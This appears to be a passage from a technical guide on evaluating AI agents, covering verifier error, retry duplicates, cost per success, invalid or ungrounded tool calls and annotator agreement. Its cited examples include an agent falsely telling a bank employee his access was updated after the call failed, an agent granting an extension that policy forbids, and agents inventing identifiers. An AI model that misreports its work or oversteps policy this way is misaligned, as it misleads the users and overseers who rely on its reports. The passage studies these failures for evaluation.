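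*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models produce wrong answers that pass a fixed check more often, so a verifier tested with one model may be less reliable with a stronger one. The paper recommends measuring the verifier's error rates again whenever the model changes. Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. If three judges each accept 84% of invalid plans, as GPT-4 did, and err independently, a majority of them will accept 93%.

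### Duplicate side effects

A retry can do harm even when it succeeds. If a call to refund a guest times out, the refund may already have gone through, and a second call may pay it again. Unlike a hotel's live booking system, most benchmarks restore the starting records before every run, and some harnesses do so before every attempt, which removes any duplicates from earlier attempts.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, measured the effect of repeating failed attempts with simulated office tools built to malfunction. At the heaviest setting, there was a 35% chance that a call would time out after reaching the server, a 25% chance that a change would stay invisible for a while, a 15% chance that only part of an action would take effect, and a 10% chance of a conflict with another user. One task was to create a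 customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. The other was to record an invoice.

One version of the agent, built on Gemini Flash-Lite, retried a failed call directly. The other looked at the records first and retried only if the action had not taken effect. It also sent an idempotency key with each call, a label by which a server can recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Both versions could retry each call once, and each ran 25 times per task and fault level. The results under the heaviest faults were:

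| | Retry directly | Check, then retry |
|---|---|---|
| Customer task: success | 64% | 100% |
| Customer task: runs with a duplicate action | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice task: success | 96% | 100% |
| Invoice task: runs with a duplicate action | 76% | 20% |

On the invoice task, the success rates are nearly equal even though the duplicate rates differ greatly. Even on the customer task, the success check must have missed some duplicates. If 64% of the direct-retry runs succeeded and 72% contained a duplicate, at least 36% did both. Mansoor and colleagues define success on this task by the customer's status and activation time, but not the number of messages. An evaluator should therefore count duplicates separately, or use a grader that checks the whole database, as ThinkingBox does.

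The experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of checking for ordinary agents, because the instructions for direct retries told the agent not to check the records, and a sensible agent might have checked them unprompted. In a separate run with moderate faults, the agent succeeded about 80% of the time when it checked but never retried, 72% when it checked and retried, and 58% when it retried directly. The first two figures are too close to rank, but most of the benefit seems to have come from the check. The checks were written by hand for two simple tasks. A check that reads an outdated copy of the records can still lead to a duplicate.

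### Cost per success and per dependable task

If each attempt costs c and succeeds independently with probability p, a success takes 1/p attempts on average and therefore costs c/p on average. An agent that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time averages 20 cents per success. One that costs 3 cents per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time averages 15 cents, so the less reliable agent looks cheaper per success.

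That is true only if the system can tell for free when an attempt has succeeded. Suppose instead that a verifier with error rates a and b checks each attempt at a cost of v. An attempt now costs c + v and yields an accepted correct result with probability p(1 − a), so

cost per correct result = (c + v) / [p(1 − a)]

The false-acceptance rate b has dropped out. A lenient verifier produces more wrong results, but it also stops sooner, and the cost per correct result stays the same. In the block-planning example, a correct plan costs 2.55 attempts with GPT-4 as the judge and 2.5 with a sound validator, if the checks cost the same. GPT-4's version also delivers 1.3 invalid plans for every valid one, and the formula puts no price on them. If each accepted wrong result costs d to put right, the figure becomes

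cost per correct result = [c + v + (1 − p) × b × d] / [p(1 − a)]

If an attempt and its check cost 10 cents and each accepted wrong plan costs $5, a correct plan costs 25 cents with the sound validator and $6.71 with GPT-4 as the judge. The total should also include any damage from duplicate actions.

A company whose customers each get one try may care more about which tasks it can safely hand over to a model. Li and colleagues estimated what each model's 20 runs on each of the 507 office tasks in ThinkingBox-Bench would cost at September 2026 public prices. They divided that total by the number of successful runs, and separately by the number of tasks the model passed all 20 times.

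| Model | Cost of all runs | Successful runs | Cost per success | Tasks passed 20 times | Cost per such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $800 | 6,278 | $0.127 | 82 | $9.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | $870 | 6,628 | $0.131 | 128 | $6.80 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | $544 | 3,819 | $0.142 | 16 | $33.98 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,721 | 5,913 | $0.291 | 231 | $7.45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $3,206 | 6,743 | $0.475 | 241 | $13.30 |

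GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest cost per success, but GPT-5.4 has the lowest cost per dependable task, meaning one the model passes every time. When the 18 models are ranked by cost per dependable task instead of cost per success, GPT-6 Astra rises from eighth place to second, because it mostly fails on the same tasks and passes many of the others every time. Kimi-K2.6 drops from third place to ninth.

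The last column divides the cost of all 10,140 runs by the number of tasks that never failed, so it would rise with more runs per task even if the model stayed the same. It is useful for ranking models tested with the same number of runs, but it is not the price of doing a task. Neither column includes what a failure costs the business, which can decide which model to choose. GPT-5.4's runs cost $70 more than GPT-5.6 Sol's and produced 350 more successes, so GPT-5.4 is the better of the two if a failure costs more than 20 cents. Claude Opus 5 cost $2,336 more than GPT-5.4 for 115 more successes, which is worthwhile only if a failure costs more than about $20, and the difference in their success rates is small enough to be chance. A hotel that passes failed requests to staff at $5 each would choose GPT-5.4.

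## Counting invalid and ungrounded actions

To prevent another failed run, an engineer has to find the action that went wrong. A tool call is invalid if the booking system can't carry it out, and ungrounded if it relies on something the agent has no evidence for. In the booking log, nine of the agent's 120 tool calls were invalid or ungrounded. A call can be both, as when the agent invents a booking reference and the system rejects it, and an evaluator should count that call once.

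### Kinds of error and what detects them

| Error | Example from a booking agent | What detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Unparseable output | It leaves out a closing bracket, so the harness can't read the call | The harness's parser |
| Nonexistent tool or object | It calls an "upgrade guest" tool that the hotel never supplied, or asks for a garden suite in a hotel without one | A schema for the tool, the environment's reply for the room |
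| Wrong argument type | It gives the number of nights as "two" where the tool requires a numeral | A schema |
| Failed precondition | It refunds a night that it has not yet cancelled | The environment's reply |
| Invented identifier that the system accepts | It enters a loyalty number that the guest never gave | Comparison with earlier observations |
| Wrong target on a screen | It clicks "Cancel booking" instead of "Change dates" | A labelled screen region |

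A schema formally describes each tool and the arguments it takes. The harness can use it to catch calls to unknown tools and arguments of the wrong type before anything runs. A schema doesn't show whether a particular booking exists or whether the guest has already checked in, so mistakes about those facts appear only in the booking system's reply.

A program can find invented identifiers by checking whether each value in a call appears in anything the agent had received by then: the guest's messages, the tool results and the hotel's policy. A loyalty number that appears in none of them is ungrounded, even if it belongs to a real member. The check works well for references and account numbers, which an agent can only copy. It raises false alarms for values the agent worked out, such as a departure date calculated from the arrival date and the number of nights. It also misses a genuine number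 that the agent copied from the wrong guest's record. A person or a second model needs to judge such cases by reading the call together with the text that preceded it.

In screen-grounding tests such as ScreenSpot-Pro, the model receives a screenshot and an instruction, and its click counts as correct if it lands inside the labelled box for the target. Suppose the "Change dates" button is 400 to 520 pixels from the left of the screen and 300 to 330 from the top. A click at (460, 345) misses it by 15 pixels. If "Cancel booking" is just below, the page will accept the click without an error. Scores on these tests measure single clicks, and a model with a 95% hit rate has only a 36% chance of making 20 clicks without a miss.

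Ji and colleagues' Mind2Web Replay test checked targets by page element rather than by coordinates. At each step of a recorded web task, the agent chose from a list of page elements that contained every correct element and up to 30 wrong ones. The test accepted an action only if the element, the operation and any typed text all matched the recording. After a rejection, the agent stayed on the same page and could try again. This check is strict and easy to automate, but it rejects actions that would reach the same result by a different route.

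### Why error messages give only a lower bound

Suppose the booking system returned an error message for five of the nine bad calls and accepted the other four. An evaluator who counted only error messages would report a bad-call rate of 4.2% (5/120) instead of 7.5% (9/120).

In *Forgetful Large Language Models*, Chen and Huang (2023) had ChatGPT, Bard and LLaMA-2 each write ten programs for a robot arm that had to pick up a measuring cylinder, pour its contents into a beaker and put it back. They separated interpretation errors, such as a missing library or an undefined function, from execution errors, such as made-up dimensions for the cylinder or a step that would drop it. The software that runs the program usually reports interpretation errors, but execution errors often show up only in what the robot does.

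All 30 programs failed and all 30 contained an execution error, but only five contained an interpretation error. Chen and Huang then gave the models a function for looking up dimensions and repeated the main constraints in the request. At least 17 of the next 30 programs completed the task, but the number with an interpretation error rose from five to 12 in their trial-by-trial results. An evaluator who had counted only error messages would have concluded that the change made the programs worse. The three models are long out of date, and ten programs each is a small sample, but error counts can mislead in the same way wherever a system accepts plausible wrong values.

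### How the definitions developed

The current measures grew out of research on household robots. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) asked language models for step-by-step plans for 88 household tasks, such as getting a glass of milk. A plan was executable if a simulator could parse every step, recognise every object and find every precondition met, such as the fridge being open before the agent took out the milk. Ten people judged whether the plans were correct, meaning that the steps would complete the task. They judged plans from the largest version of GPT-3 correct 77.9% of the time, but only 7.8% of that model's plans were executable. A step such as "microwave the chocolate milk" makes sense to a person, but the simulator had no such action.

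GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, a smaller and weaker model, reached 39.4% executability, compared with 7.8% for GPT-3. Huang and colleagues found that the smaller models often ignored the task and repeated the example plan in their instructions. GPT-2's plans were also shorter, averaging 4.24 steps compared with GPT-3's 9.72, and one bad step makes a whole plan unexecutable. If every step in a plan had the same independent chance of being valid, that chance would be about 80% for GPT-2 (0.394^(1/4.24)) and 77% for GPT-3 (0.078^(1/9.72)), so a fivefold difference per plan could arise from almost no difference per step.

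*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn et al., 2022) measured planning and execution separately on a physical robot. For each of 101 kitchen instructions, three people judged whether the robot's chosen skills would fulfil the instruction, and three watched the robot and judged whether it had done so. At least two of the three had to agree. In a mock kitchen where the robot had trained, planning succeeded 84% of the time and execution 74%. In a real office kitchen, the rates were 81% and 60%. Because the planning success rate barely changed, most of the extra failures in the office kitchen came from carrying out the plan.

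The language model in this system only scored skills from a fixed list, so it could not name one that the robot lacked. The system multiplied each score by an estimate of the robot's chance of completing that skill in its current situation. Without this estimate, planning success in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. On 11 instructions that depended on the state of the robot and its surroundings, success fell from 64% to 18%. A fixed list rules out nonexistent actions, but the model can still choose one that doesn't fit the situation.

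Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentBench*, tested 27 models in eight environments and recorded why each run ended: the agent finished, reached a limit on turns or context, broke the required format, or chose an action outside the allowed set. Format errors ended 53.3% of runs on database tasks, and invalid actions ended 64.1% of runs in ALFWorld, a household game. These shares depend on the harness as well as the models. For example, a single format error ended a database run because the harness allowed no retry.

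*AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports grounding accuracy, the percentage of an agent's actions that are valid, and lets a run continue after an invalid action. In the same household game, GPT-4's grounding accuracy was 82.6%. If the errors fell at random, only 15% of ten-action runs would contain none (0.826^10). A harness that stopped at the first invalid action would have ended the other 85%, even though the model's behaviour up to that point would have been the same.

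The environment also has a large effect on this measure. GPT-4's grounding accuracy ranged from 22.8% in a simulated science laboratory to 100% in a set of text adventures. Of the 17 models that Ma and colleagues list, 16 scored above 96% in the text adventures. One of them, Mistral-7b, scored only 7.9% in the laboratory. Grounding accuracies are therefore comparable only within one environment, and an average over several environments depends heavily on which ones the evaluator chose.

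*Embodied Agent Interface* (2024) added a classification of the reasons a household plan can't run: missing steps, additional steps, steps in the wrong order, and affordance errors, in which an object doesn't allow the action, such as trying to open a cushion. This helps an engineer choose a remedy, since a missing step might call for a better description of preconditions and an affordance error for a better description of objects. But the simulator may stop at the first action it can't carry out. A plan with five faults then counts the same as a plan with one, and the totals show which errors come first rather than which are most common.

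### Measures in current use

In *LiveClawBench*, Long, Du and colleagues (2026) count action errors automatically from the logs of 17 models working as personal assistants on tasks involving email, calendars, shopping and files. Their error rate is the share of tool calls whose reply contains an error word. They describe it as a lower bound because it ignores calls that run but do the wrong thing. The word search can also overcount, since it would flag an email about a "billing error" or a server fault that the agent did not cause. An evaluator has to remove such cases before treating the rate as a minimum.

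Long and colleagues also measure something that produces no error message, the blind-edit rate:

blind-edit rate = changes to files the agent had not read / all changes to files

A hotel could compute the same rate, without an answer key, for bookings that the agent changed without first looking them up. A blind edit is only a warning sign, because an agent has nothing to read before it creates a new file, and it can still change a booking wrongly after reading it.

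Ji and colleagues' Sentry, the system that gives an agent advice after a failure, uses a language model to classify failures. Action-validity failures are calls that the environment cannot execute, such as those that are malformed, lack an argument or use an unsupported tool. Reasoning and grounding failures include unsupported facts, drift away from the user's goal, and actions that contradict the agent's own reasoning. Progress failures include loops and stopping too early. Only some of these failures are grounding errors as defined here. For example, an agent that books the cheapest room but overlooks the guest's request for free cancellation has drifted from the user's goal, but it may not have invented any information.

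Sentry detected 939 failures on four benchmarks and resolved 81.7% of them. It resolved 92.6% of action-validity failures, 64.0% of progress failures and 70.2% of reasoning and grounding failures. These rates average 81.7% only if action-validity failures made up between 51% and 62% of the total. A check that tested only whether calls were executable would therefore have missed the other 38% to 49%.

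### Agreement between annotators

Someone has to check a model that labels errors, and people don't always agree on what counts as one. The usual measure of agreement between two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

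Two members of Ji and colleagues' team independently labelled 200 short extracts from Sentry's runs. They first decided whether the agent needed help, without knowing whether Sentry had stepped in. If Sentry had stepped in, they also judged its advice and, for most of these extracts, whether the agent recovered. The last column below is derived from the published agreement and kappa.

| Question | Extracts | Agreement | κ | Agreement expected by chance |
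|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent need help? | 200 | 94.5% | 0.89 | 50% |
| Did it recover? | 99 | 90.9% | 0.82 | 49% |
| Was the advice helpful? | 113 | 95.6% | 0.82 | 76% |

The annotators agreed most often about the advice, but kappa is no higher for advice than for recovery, because both judged most of the advice helpful and so would often have agreed by chance.

Chance agreement is even higher for rare errors. If two annotators each flagged 7.5% of the booking agent's calls at random, they would agree on 86% of all calls (0.925² + 0.075²). Actual agreement of 95% would then give a kappa of only 0.64. Sentry had stepped in on 113 of the 200 extracts, so failures were far more common in that sample than in a typical log. The high kappas may therefore not hold for typical logs.

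None of the three questions covered the type of failure, so the annotators could agree that an agent needed help but disagree about whether it had invented a fact or contradicted its own reasoning. The study supports labels that mark where something went wrong, but it did not test the breakdown by type. An evaluator who publishes such a breakdown should measure agreement on the types.

False alarms also matter more when errors are rare. Suppose a detector finds all nine of the booking agent's bad calls and wrongly flags 5% of the 111 sound ones. It will flag about 15 calls, so the reported error rate will be 12% instead of 7.5%. The correction for a grader's error rates, described earlier for whole runs, works for single calls too.

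### Choosing the denominator

The booking agent's error rate is 7.5% per call but 40% per run, because each run makes about eight calls. The per-run rate grows with the length of the task. If each call had an independent 7.5% chance of being bad, 46% of eight-call runs would contain at least one bad call, compared with 96% of 40-call runs. Comparing agents by their per-run rates therefore favours those that have shorter tasks or give up early.

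The rate per call has the opposite weakness, because harmless calls lower it. If the booking agent had made the same nine mistakes but another 120 valid, unnecessary look-ups, its rate would have halved to 3.75%.

Repeated calls can reverse a comparison between two agents. Suppose each agent does ten runs and normally makes eight calls per run. In two runs, agent A searches for a room type under the wrong name and repeats the identical search ten times before finding the right name and completing the booking. Agent B never repeats a call, but in five runs one of its eight calls cancels the wrong guest's booking.

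| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 100 | 80 |
| Bad calls | 20 | 5 |
| Bad calls as a share of all calls | 20% | 6.3% |
| The same, counting identical calls in a run once | 2.4% | 6.3% |
| Runs with at least one bad call | 20% | 50% |
| Runs in which a bad call changed a record | 0% | 50% |

Measured per call, agent A looks three times as bad as agent B, although its mistakes harmed no guests. Counting identical calls only once makes A look better than B, because A made only two different mistakes, one in each affected run.

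Agent A's loops still waste time and money, so the evaluator should report them separately. One way is to use Long and colleagues' redundancy rate, which is 1 minus the ratio of distinct calls to total calls. Two calls are the same if they use the same tool with the same arguments. Each of A's two bad runs has 18 calls. If the eight normal calls all differ, nine of the 18 are distinct, and the redundancy rate is 1 − 9/18 = 50%.

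For a hotel, the most useful denominator is often the number of calls that change records, since a mistaken look-up rarely hurts anyone. If 20 of the booking agent's 120 calls changed something and three of those were ungrounded, the error rate would be 15% of changes but only 2.5% of all calls. If a report gives these counts and the number of affected runs, readers can calculate whichever rate they need. As with success rates, the evaluator should also calculate the rate for each task before averaging, because otherwise the tasks with the longest runs dominate the result.

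### Calls that the harness repairs

Sentry checks each action against the schema before it reaches the environment. If the action is invalid, Sentry instead returns it to the agent with the schema for correction, which counts as a retry.

Suppose an agent proposes 120 actions, nine of them bad, and the harness gets four of the nine corrected before they run. The agent's error rate is 9/120 = 7.5%, but the rate among executed actions is 5/120 = 4.2%. The 7.5% rate is the right one for comparing models, because it doesn't credit a model with the harness's work, while the 4.2% rate is the right one for predicting the effects on the hotel's records. An evaluator can report both rates only if the harness logs both the original and corrected actions.

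A harness can also replace a bad action without asking the agent. Huang and colleagues used a second language model to replace each proposed step with the most similar of the 47,522 actions their simulator allowed. They also gave the planning model a more relevant example and showed it the replacement steps as it wrote the rest of the plan.

| Model | Executable before | Executable after | Correct before | Correct after |
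|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex 12B | 18.1% | 78.6% | 64.9% | 54.9% |
| GPT-3 175B | 7.8% | 73.1% | 77.9% | 66.1% |

Executability rose by 60 points or more, while correctness fell by 10 to 12. The ten judges differed enough that chance could explain the fall in correctness for either model alone. But it occurred in both models, and Huang and colleagues found causes when they read the plans. The replacement step mishandled compound instructions, such as brushing teeth with a toothbrush and toothpaste, and some plans ended too early.

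The method was still worth using. Without it, at most 7.8% of GPT-3's plans could have been both executable and correct. With it, 73.1% were executable and 66.1% were correct, so at least 39% must have been both. But the rise in executability overstates the improvement, because some plans that had failed visibly now ran and did the wrong thing.

If a hotel-booking agent asks for a garden suite and the harness substitutes the closest name on its list, a single room with a garden view, the booking goes through without an error. So an evaluator should check the substituted action against the guest's request and count it as ungrounded if nothing in the conversation supports it.

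## How action errors relate to task success

In the booking log, 7.5% of calls were bad and a run averaged eight calls. The hotel observed a 53% success rate, which is only coincidentally close to the 0.925^8 = 54% expected if bad calls fell at random and every one ruined its run. Seven runs failed but only six contained a bad call, so at least one run failed without any. All the failures also came from two of the three tasks, whereas random errors would have spread them over all three.

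### A formula with recovery

Suppose a task takes T actions, and each contains an error with probability e, whatever happened before. If any error ruins the run, the run succeeds with probability (1 − e)^T, as in Yang's model of a first attempt. Now suppose that the agent or its harness repairs a share r of the errors before they do lasting harm. Each action then ruins the run with probability e(1 − r), so

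success rate = (1 − e(1 − r))^T

With an error rate of 2% and 50 actions, the result depends almost entirely on r:

| Share of errors repaired | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

An evaluator who only counted errors would record 2% in every row. The formula can also be used to estimate how many errors an agent repairs from its success rate. An agent that completes 80% of its 50-action tasks makes an error that causes the task to fail on 1 − 0.8^(1/50) = 0.45% of its actions. If 2% of the actions in its log are errors, it repaired about 78% of them. This estimate ignores the extra actions that repairs take, which can also go wrong.

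If an agent cannot recover from errors and each step succeeds with probability p, its success rate is at least s on tasks of up to ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that a gain too small to notice on short tests can matter greatly on long ones. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases the task length at which half the runs succeed from about 69 steps to about 693.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every action is equally likely to go wrong and that tasks of the same length are equally hard. Sinha and colleagues' own experiment, in which models kept a running total of numbers, contradicts the second assumption. When Qwen3-32B answered without written reasoning, its accuracy per turn fell as the run went on. It was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per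 turn, 86% of runs would have had no mistakes by then.

### Success on short and long tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models 23,392 times in total on 396 tasks, grouped by how long a person would need to complete them. With a standard harness, the average success rate was 76% on tasks of up to 5 minutes, 60% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52% on longer tasks.

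They conclude that success declines faster than (1 − e)^T. One of their two examples is Qwen3 30B, which completed 75.8% of the shortest tasks and 22.2% of those lasting 30 minutes to two hours. They treat one longer task as equivalent to four short ones, which gives 0.758^4 = 33%. But by the same calculation, eight of the ten models did better than the formula. Mistral Small 3.2, for example, completed 62.6% of the longer tasks, where the formula gives 29.5%. The factor of four is also too low if length is measured in human time, since 30 minutes is six times 5 minutes. With a factor of six, all ten models did better than the formula.

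Human time may be the wrong measure of T, though. According to Khanal and colleagues, document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while programming tasks of the same duration need 15 to 25. If each call had a 2% chance of making the task fail, the success rate would be 89% for tasks with six calls and 67% for tasks with 20. In their study, a score that gives partial credit fell from 0.90 on the shortest programming tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document tasks.

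Longer tasks may also be harder from the first action. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first subtask in 1% of its runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to agents persisting in early errors, but the greater difficulty of the longer tasks is at least as likely an explanation, because a run that fails at the first subtask has had little time to accumulate errors.

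### The dispute over constant risk

The research organisation METR measures AI progress by the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. This is the same formula with minutes in place of actions. It gives each agent a half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the success rate. The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should then be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured these lengths as 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recover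 poorly from mistakes.

He withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve:

success rate = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here t is the task's length and s sets the scale. The risk of failure per minute is constant if k = 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, and mostly near 0.6. The value of k matters most at high success rates. An agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would reach a 99% success rate on 52-second tasks if k = 1, but only on 3-second tasks if k = 0.6. Ord also warns that another curve, which fits the data about equally well, gives a 99% length 20 times longer than this one.

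A curve can fall like this even if the risk is constant within every task. For example, half of an agent's tasks might carry a 1% risk of fatal error per action and the other half 10%.

| Actions | Success, low-risk tasks | Success, high-risk tasks | Average | Average if all tasks carried the same risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 63% | 63% |
| 20 | 82% | 12% | 47% | 39% |
| 40 | 67% | 1% | 34% | 15% |

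The average declines more slowly than it would under a constant risk, because most of the successes on long tasks come from the low-risk half. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's cannot rule out a risk that rises within each task, however precisely METR measures them.

Evaluators can use repeated runs of the same task to estimate k, even if difficulty varies from task to task. Suppose one run of a task with length t and difficulty Z succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k). Two independent runs both succeed with probability exp(−2Z(t/s)^k), which is also the chance that a single run succeeds on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. If the risk is constant (k = 1), two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task. If k = 2, they are as likely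 as one success on a 1.4-hour task. An evaluator can therefore estimate k by comparing pass^2, the rate at which two runs both succeed, with pass@1, the rate at which one run succeeds, across task lengths.

Zhao applied this to two releases of METR's data and found no evidence of falling risk for any model. For the five strongest models in the older release, the estimates pointed to rising risk, even when Zhao used only pairs of runs started at different times, which are less likely to share a server fault. The evidence for rising risk was weaker in the newer release. Three of the five strong models with enough such pairs showed it, but none of ten models did when Zhao used all pairs of runs and included only tasks whose human completion times METR had measured rather than estimated.

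A k above 1 could mean that errors compound within a run. It could also mean that tasks that take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for agents. METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't include the same task at several lengths.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, varied task length directly, using artificial tasks such as keeping account balances or following a hidden chain of links with tool calls. Of three candidate curves, the one that assumes a constant risk of failure per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet within long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. That may partly reflect earlier mistakes carried forward, because a wrong balance stays wrong. In the link-following task, success sometimes dropped suddenly instead of declining steadily. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded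 in every run with 2 or 4 links, 87% of runs with 8 and 13% with 16. A constant risk fitted to the 8-link result would predict about 75% for 16 links. Most of the models are old and each of these rates probably comes from only 15 runs, but the results show why an evaluator shouldn't extrapolate from short tasks to long ones.

### Similar error rates, different success rates

The 507 office tasks in ThinkingBox-Bench allow a comparison at similar lengths. Li and colleagues report each model's average number of tool calls and tool errors per run. The second column below shows errors per call, and the third shows the formula's success rate if every error is fatal.

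| Model | Errors per call | Success if every error were fatal | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.2% | 16% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 11% | 65.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5% | 16% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15.1% | 16% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.5% | 13% | 5.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 17.8% | 34% | 0.2% |

Qwen3.6-27B had the lowest error rate of all 18 models but half the success rate of Claude Opus 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-9B had the same error rate, but Sonnet succeeded ten times as often. According to the formula, about 70% of Sonnet's errors must have been repaired or harmless, as a failed search often is. No value of r fits Qwen3.5-9B, because its success rate was lower than the formula predicts even if every error was fatal. It must have failed many runs through mistakes that produced no error message.

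Li and colleagues give an example of a run in which every tool call worked but the task failed. A car-insurance customer was seven days late with a $210 payment and asked for an extension. The agent confirmed her identity and looked up her history, which showed two earlier payment arrangements in 12 months, the most that company policy allowed for her type of account. It noted both in the support ticket but still granted a third, closed the ticket and told her the new due date. None of its eight tool calls returned an error or used an invented value, so its grounding error rate was zero.

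### What ThinkingBox's failure types count

Li and colleagues sorted failed runs into four types with a program that applied the following rules in order and stopped at the first match. The last column shows the average percentage across 14 models.

| Order | Type | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A tool error, failed precondition or failed lookup that the agent did not recover from | 79.9% |
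| 2 | No call to make a required change | 2.9% |
| 3 | An incomplete or premature reply to the customer | 7.0% |
| 4 | A successful change that left the wrong records | 10.3% |

The first figure can be consistent with their claim that many failed runs end cleanly after valid changes to the records, because one run can fit both descriptions. An agent may fail to look up one record, change another successfully and then announce that it has finished. In the test of weaker graders, 80.9% of 12 models' failed runs ended with a completion marker after a call to a tool that changes records. If this percentage and the first figure described the same set of runs, at least 61% of those runs would have to fit both descriptions.

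The 80.9% also seems to include runs in which the attempted change failed. In one, a newly promoted bank employee asked for permission to edit records in an administration tool. To grant it, the agent called a tool that changes records, but the system rejected the call because the employee already had read-only access. The agent needed to remove the old permission first. Instead, it told him that it had updated his access and ended the conversation.

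The 10.3% understates how often wrong updates happen because the program checks for them last. Among the failed runs of the 12 models, 43.3% left at least one unintended extra change in the database. A figure of that kind is more useful to a hotel that wants to know how often an agent damages its records. Wrong updates also varied with the type of work, making up 29.9% of failures in car insurance but only 3.5% in travel.

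The labels also do not show that tool errors caused 79.9% of failures. Li and colleagues classified only failed runs, so the table does not show how many successful runs also contained an unrepaired error. An evaluator should compare runs with and without such errors on the same task. For the partial refund, that comparison would show no difference in success rate, however many errors the log contained, because the booking agent never completed that task.

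### Two systems measured at both levels

*AutoDroid* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024), an early system for operating Android phone apps, chose the right action 90.9% of the time and completed 71.3% of its tasks. If errors were independent and any error made the task fail, those figures would imply tasks of about three and a half actions. With the same accuracy and assumptions, a 20-action task would succeed 15% of the time.

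*Lang2Manip* (Ud Din, Rosell and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to plan how a simulated robot arm would put a marker and an eraser into a holder. Each plan needed two actions to pick things up and two to put them down. The system completed 17 of 20 trials (85%). In two trials (10%), the plan had errors such as malformed output, missing arguments or steps in an inconsistent order. The software that calculates the arm's movements succeeded 92% of the time.

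Three of the 20 trials failed, and plan errors caused at most two of those failures, so at least one trial failed despite an error-free plan. The robot also seems to have recovered from some failed movements. If each of four movements succeeds 92% of the time, all four succeed in 72% of runs. Multiplying that by the 90% of trials with sound plans gives an expected success rate of 64%, well below the observed 85%. The system asks the language model to reconsider when the robot can't reach a position, which may explain the difference, but 20 trials of one task are too few to be sure.

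### Forcing valid output

Developers can prevent many invalid calls with constrained decoding, in which the software that serves the model gives zero probability to any next token that would break the required format. The output then always parses, and if the schema is strict enough, it also names a real tool and gives arguments of the right type. This eliminates format errors, but the task success rate may hardly change because the harness was often repairing those errors already.

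Suppose a run consists of 50 actions. Each action has a 2% chance of a format error, and the harness repairs 95% of these errors by asking again. Each action also has a separate 1% chance of a wrong choice that nothing repairs. The fatal error rate per action is then 0.1% + 1% = 1.1%, and 57.5% of runs succeed. Constrained decoding eliminates the format errors, but this raises the success rate by only three percentage points, to 60.5%.

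Constraining the format can even lower task success. A badly formatted call sometimes means that the model has no suitable value, and the constraint forces it to give one anyway. For example, an agent without the guest's loyalty number might previously have left the field empty and received an error. With the constraint, it makes up a number in the right format, which the booking system may accept. If half of the former format errors become valid but fatally wrong calls, the fatal error rate is 2% and success drops to 36%. Developers can reduce this risk by including a valid way to decline, such as a call that asks the guest for the missing detail.

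In Huang and colleagues' household planner, the closest measured case to constrained decoding, replacing each proposed step with an allowed one made more plans executable but fewer correct. The experiment doesn't test constrained decoding directly, because the planner replaced each step after the model had written it.

Other studies put limits on the possible gain from preventing format errors. Sinha and colleagues found that these errors were not the main cause of failure in their running-total task. In Mittal's tests, 21% of runs contained at least one reply that the harness couldn't parse, so preventing such replies could have rescued at most 21% of runs. Lang2Manip's instructions asked for a format without enforcing it, and preventing format errors there could have avoided at most two of the three failures.

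Preventing format errors should raise task success most where the harness allows no retries, as in AgentBench's database tasks. A developer can estimate the gain in advance by counting the failed runs in which a format error was never corrected.

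## How many tasks and runs are needed

The booking agent's 53% success rate comes from five runs of each of three tasks. If the hotel repeated the test, it would probably get a slightly different figure, and with three other tasks it might get a very different one. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies between such repeats. With many tasks, the true value lies within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate in about 95% of tests. This range is called a 95% confidence interval.

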